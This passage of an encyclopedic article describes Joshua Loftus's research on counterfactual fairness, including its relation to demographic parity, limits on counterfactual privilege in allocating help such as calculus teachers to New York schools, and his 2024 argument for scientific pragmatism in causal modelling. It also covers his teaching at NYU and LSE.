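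### Whether it reduces to demographic parity

In 2023 Lucas Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter argued that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity, the requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every protected group. If so, the causal model would be unnecessary, because anyone can check demographic parity from the predictions alone.

Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in simple cases, but not in general. If a prediction depends only on U, and U has the same distribution in every group, then so does the prediction. Bhadane and colleagues prove the implication for the Berkeley graph when no hidden factor affects both department choice and admission. However, a mother's race affects her child's race and not the other way round, so the mother's race is a non-descendant of the child's. A prediction based on it would be counterfactually fair while differing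 sharply between groups. Kusner and colleagues respond that anyone who protects race should normally protect the mother's race too. Silva adds that the definition leaves this decision to the user.

Silva's rebuttal concentrates on the opposite claim, that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Suppose a college ranks applicants by how many standard deviations their exam score is above or below their own group's average. If scores are normally distributed in both groups, the rankings have the same distribution too, and demographic parity holds. For an applicant one standard deviation above average, the ranking she would have had in the other group depends on the correlation, ρ, between the scores that the same person would get in each group. If ρ is 1, she would again be one standard deviation above average, and the ranking is counterfactually fair to her. If ρ is 0.5, her expected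 ranking would be only half a standard deviation above average, and the ranking is not counterfactually fair. Nobody can measure ρ, because no applicant takes the exam as a member of both groups.

The counterexample refutes the general claim, but Silva concedes that the two criteria can coincide under strong assumptions, such as X = A + U with the same U in both groups, which forces ρ to be 1. The red-car example makes this assumption, and the law school's remainder model makes a similar one. Rosenblatt and Witter's claim therefore has some truth for the simplest models, which are also the easiest to use. When the criteria differ, the difference can depend on a quantity that no experiment could measure.

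Later papers disagree on whether the criteria are equivalent. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats the equivalence as an established result. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the criteria apart for a practical reason, which is that a university could achieve demographic parity even if the only women it admitted were those who had faced few barriers.

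Silva takes another criticism more seriously, one that a NIPS referee had already raised in 2017. If customers avoid businesses owned by women, a fair prediction may get a woman a loan, but her business will still be more likely to fail. She could end up in debt because the lender ignored a real risk. At the time, the team hoped that fair lending would produce more successful businesses owned by women and gradually weaken the prejudice, but admitted that nobody could calculate this precisely. Silva later argued that institutions should bear more of the consequences of failure, for example through public funds that share the risk of a loan, or quick transfers for students who struggle on a demanding course.

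## Research and teaching at NYU and the LSE, 2017 to 2026

Counterfactual fairness applies to predictions but not to what happens afterwards, such as whether a borrower can repay a fairly granted loan. After Loftus moved to NYU, he and his Turing Institute collaborators worked on this gap. In *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact*, Kusner, Russell and colleagues (2019) point out that institutions control their predictions fully but the effects on people's lives only partly. A law school decides whom to admit, but a graduate's salary five years later also depends on employers, some of whom discriminate. The researchers therefore study how to distribute a limited amount of help in an unfair world.

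### Counterfactual privilege

The simplest policy is to help whoever will benefit most, but because of discrimination, those may be people who are already better off. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, an earlier version of the paper, give the example of a subsidy for moving to an area with better transport. The subsidy raises expected income over ten years by $100,000 for a minority applicant and $150,000 for a majority applicant. If there is money for only one subsidy, maximising total income always gives it to the majority applicant.

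Their remedy is to limit counterfactual privilege, which is how much better a person does than they would have done as a member of another group:

E[Y(a, z) | A = a, X = x] − E[Y(a′, z) | A = a, X = x] ≤ τ

Y is the outcome, E is its expected value and z is the list of who gets help. The person's actual group is a, any other group is a′, and X is whatever else is known about them. The limit, τ, applies to everyone. A majority applicant who gets the subsidy has a privilege of $50,000, so a limit of $20,000 rules that out. The subsidy then goes to the minority applicant, whose privilege is −$50,000. This reduces the total gain from $150,000 to $100,000.

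The limit applies in only one direction. If it applied to the size of the difference, whatever its sign, the minority applicant would break it too and nobody could get the subsidy. The limit also can't help when the subsidy is worth the same to everyone. If the majority starts $50,000 ahead, every allocation leaves that gap in place, and only a different kind of policy could close it.

Help for one person can also affect others, which statisticians call interference. In the 2019 version of the example, two neighbours have the same qualifications but different races. When one moves out, property prices fall and the other loses income:

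| Who gets the subsidy | Majority neighbour's income | Minority neighbour's income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority neighbour | $100,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| Minority neighbour | $60,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 |

The totals are equal, but the gap between the neighbours is $90,000 in one case and $10,000 in the other. Kusner and colleagues use each neighbour as a stand-in for the other's counterfactual, and conclude that a limit of zero would send the subsidy to the minority neighbour. But they check only the recipient. The majority neighbour would still be $10,000 ahead, so by the paper's definition neither allocation passes unless the limit is at least $10,000.

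### Calculus teachers for 25 schools

The main test used data on 345 public high schools in New York City. Kusner and colleagues imagined that the US Department of Education would pay for calculus teachers at 25 of them, to raise the share of pupils who take college entrance exams. Because pupils can often take a class at a nearby school if their own doesn't offer it, the model lets a new teacher affect exam-taking at neighbouring schools, with a weaker effect on those farther away. It also includes the number of counsellors and whether advanced courses are available, and the effect of each factor depends on the school's racial mix. To measure privilege, the team compared each school with imaginary versions of itself whose pupils were all black, all Hispanic or all white.

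There are more than 10³⁷ ways to choose 25 schools from 345, too many to try one by one. The team wrote the choice as an integer program, a standard type of problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers (here 1 for a teacher and 0 for none). Software found the best allocation in under five minutes.

Without a limit on privilege, 23 of the 25 teachers went to majority-white schools. Under a tight limit, the teachers went to majority-black and majority-Hispanic schools. As the limit loosened, more majority-white schools received a teacher.

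The experiment shows that the method can redirect resources, but it is poor evidence that calculus teachers would raise exam-taking. Kusner and colleagues estimated the teachers' effect by comparing existing schools, and their model leaves out family income. If richer schools are more likely both to teach calculus and to send pupils to the exams, the model exaggerates what a teacher would achieve. An education department would want a trial first. Kusner and colleagues also offer a version of the limit that uses only characteristics unaffected by race. They say experiments could in principle supply the estimates it needs, whereas counterfactual fairness generally requires assumptions that no trial can test.

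Loftus continued this work with Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at NYU. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, start from the same distinction between fair predictions and fair effects. *Research* lists two more papers from the collaboration. One, written with Ke Yang in 2021, is about ranking people fairly when disadvantages such as racism and sexism combine. The other, also written with Lucius Bynum, in 2023, uses counterfactuals to consider what a choice would do for a person in the future, as well as what might have happened in the past.

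### The *Nature* comment and the 2020 lecture

In February 2020 Loftus and Kusner made the case for causal models to a wider audience in a comment in *Nature*. Stoyanovich and Wood reprinted it in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness*, a set of readings for an NYU course on responsible data science.

Loftus and Kusner describe three ways to test an algorithm with a causal model. The first is to change a fact about a person and ask, for example, whether a visa applicant would have succeeded had they been Christian. The second is to see how much a conclusion depends on something nobody can measure. In a model of criminal trials, a researcher could vary the assumed racism of juries and see how much that changes the estimated effect of good legal representation on verdicts. The third is to follow a decision's later effects. A scholarship might let a single parent work fewer hours and study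 more, raising their grades and their chance of getting into law school.

They also recommend working with social scientists and with the people whom algorithms affect, and they propose an international regulatory institute with a rotating panel of such people. They say some problems should not be given to an algorithm at all. One warning sign is that a characteristic such as ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information in the causal graph, because an algorithm would then "paper over a system that needs fundamental change". This warning sign is present even in the team's own best-known test, the law school example from 2017, where they had assumed that race and sex influence every grade and exam score.

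Loftus was more tentative in the NYU lecture that month. He wrote on one slide, "I do not advocate everyone use the counterfactual definition of fairness," and added that there may be no single right answer. He presented the definition as a tool for finding the limits of other approaches, and called demographic parity his favourite definition for its "elegant simplicity".

The lecture also covered the conflict between equal treatment and equal outcomes. Unless the world is already fair, an algorithm can achieve both only in trivial ways, such as jailing everyone. Causal models let an analyst treat some pathways from race or sex to an outcome as fair and others as unfair. Loftus thought this didn't resolve the conflict, because "People will disagree about pathways". He still believed causal research was the right course, and hoped people would come to understand the causes of unfairness well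 enough to agree.

That hope seems too optimistic. The dispute over the Berkeley admissions is partly about responsibility, which research into causes can't settle.

Loftus thought some of these disputes were one-sided. His slides include a 2019 study of fatal police shootings in the United States. In that study, the disparity against black people disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared shootings with violent crime rates instead of population. Critics replied that the analysis could not support the original claims. In the lecture, Loftus calls one side of this decades-old debate "obviously wrong". Judging by the next slides, on how police patrols shape crime data, he meant the side that adjusts for crime.

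### The case for scientific pragmatism

Loftus gives the fullest statement of his views in a 2024 conference paper, "Position: The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism". He argues that two attitudes are holding causal methods back. Some scientists accept only models they consider correct, while computer scientists tend to prefer methods that need few assumptions and run automatically at scale.

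A causal model needs more assumptions than one that only predicts, but it can answer more questions. Suppose that children with more books at home get better grades. The number of books might predict grades equally well whether the books help or having educated parents explains both the books and the grades. Giving families free books would raise grades only in the first case, so a government deciding whether to buy them needs a causal model.

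Loftus thinks most researchers want causal answers even when they use predictive models. He cites a review of observational studies published in four leading medical journals in 2010. The authors recommended a medical practice in 56% of the studies, and they called for a randomised trial to confirm the result in only 14% of that group. He suspects a preference for predictive models is often a way to avoid responsibility. An author who writes that X "drives" or "is linked to" Y leaves the causal conclusion to readers, who know less about the study's limits. He admits he has no evidence for this suspicion.

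He therefore wants reviewers to apply the same standards to causal and predictive models. He thinks they should not penalise a causal paper for stating its assumptions when a predictive paper implies the same conclusion without stating any. He also wants critics to check whether their objections apply to predictive models. The difficulty of defining race, for instance, affects any model that uses it. The objection that no experiment can change a person's race applies specifically to causal models, and Loftus calls it reasonable, citing Kohler-Hausmann and Hu. His co-author Silva was much less conciliatory, calling the argument a zombie in the same year. Loftus suggests that causal models can be adapted in response to the objection, and gives his papers with Bynum and Stoyanovich as examples.

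Stating more assumptions also gives other researchers more ways to prove a model wrong, which Loftus thinks is usually good for science. If a trial finds that free books have no effect on grades, it refutes the causal model but not the predictive one. Loftus makes a similar case for "strong assumptions for the sake of interpretability, transparency, and falsifiability" in *Fair algorithms, causality, and measurement*, the abstract of a keynote for the Psychometric Society. His fairness work is more transparent than falsifiable, because counterfactual fairness can depend on quantities that no experiment could measure.

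The pragmatism in the paper's subtitle means judging a model by whether it is useful for a particular purpose. An engineer can design a self-driving car with classical mechanics, even though the theory fails near the speed of light. Loftus thinks the main danger is copying the outward form of a successful method without understanding it. He thinks this danger may be worse in machine learning, where students can quickly get impressive results from automated tools.

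He adds that people have many values, some of which nobody can measure, so no single score can identify the best model. He thinks machine learning researchers have the skills to use causal models well, but that their field mostly rewards accuracy on standard prediction tasks. He worries that systems built for automation and scale will crowd out values that don't fit those tasks.

His view of AI follows from this. He writes that humans are "the ultimate source and arbiters of values", that the real "agents" are the people who start a software process, and that the software is their tool. He objects to terms such as "human-in-the-loop" because they imply there could be an alternative without humans.

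The figures in *Position* support its claim that researchers slip into causal conclusions, but not one of its main complaints, that reviewers treat causal papers more harshly. Judging a model by its usefulness is also risky when the people who choose it are not the people it affects. An insurer, for example, might find a causal model useful because it justifies higher prices. Loftus's best protection against this is his insistence on stating assumptions openly, so that customers or regulators can challenge them.

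He ends by hoping that scientists will come to report their findings as causal models instead of "less interesting" significance tests, including tests of regression coefficients, the subject of his doctorate.

### Predictions as interventions

The idea behind the school experiment, that a prediction affects people through how it is used, has since become a broader research programme. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that an institution that adopts a predictive algorithm is changing its policy. They want researchers to judge such systems by their effects on decisions and on people's lives, as well as by their accuracy. The working paper grew out of a five-day workshop in Banff, Canada. Loftus and his critic Lily Hu are among its 35 authors, but Loftus is not one of the three lead authors.

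The results they collect are mixed. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that an advising programme guided by data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out of school suggested little or no benefit. In another trial, caseworkers largely ignored software recommendations about which employment programme would best suit each jobseeker, so even perfectly fair recommendations would have changed little.

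In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) goes further. He argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair in itself is "effectively a category error", because harm depends on the institution that uses it. He is criticizing the whole field of algorithmic fairness, and he co-wrote the working paper with 34 others.

### Teaching and current position

Loftus's doctoral students at NYU included Weichi Yao and Margarita Boyarskaya. In the 2020 lecture, he credited Boyarskaya as a collaborator on the fairness research. Loftus also co-wrote three of the four readings that Stoyanovich and Wood set for the week on fairness and causality in NYU's responsible data science course.

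In a statement from after he joined LSE, Loftus says that he has taught courses "from introductory to advanced statistics and machine learning", and that he stresses ethical practice and reproducible results in all of them. He was also developing an LSE course called Ethical Data Science, which would combine case studies and philosophy with quantitative work on the ethical effects of data science. He thinks data science needs such training because, unlike medicine or engineering, it has no settled professional ethics. He contrasts the engineers' pledge to put public welfare first with Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things". He writes that education exists to "evolve institutions and culture for the better".

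LSE gave him a sabbatical for all of 2025/26, so he had probably returned to teaching by late 2026. The department's staff list, *People*, gives his title as assistant professor.
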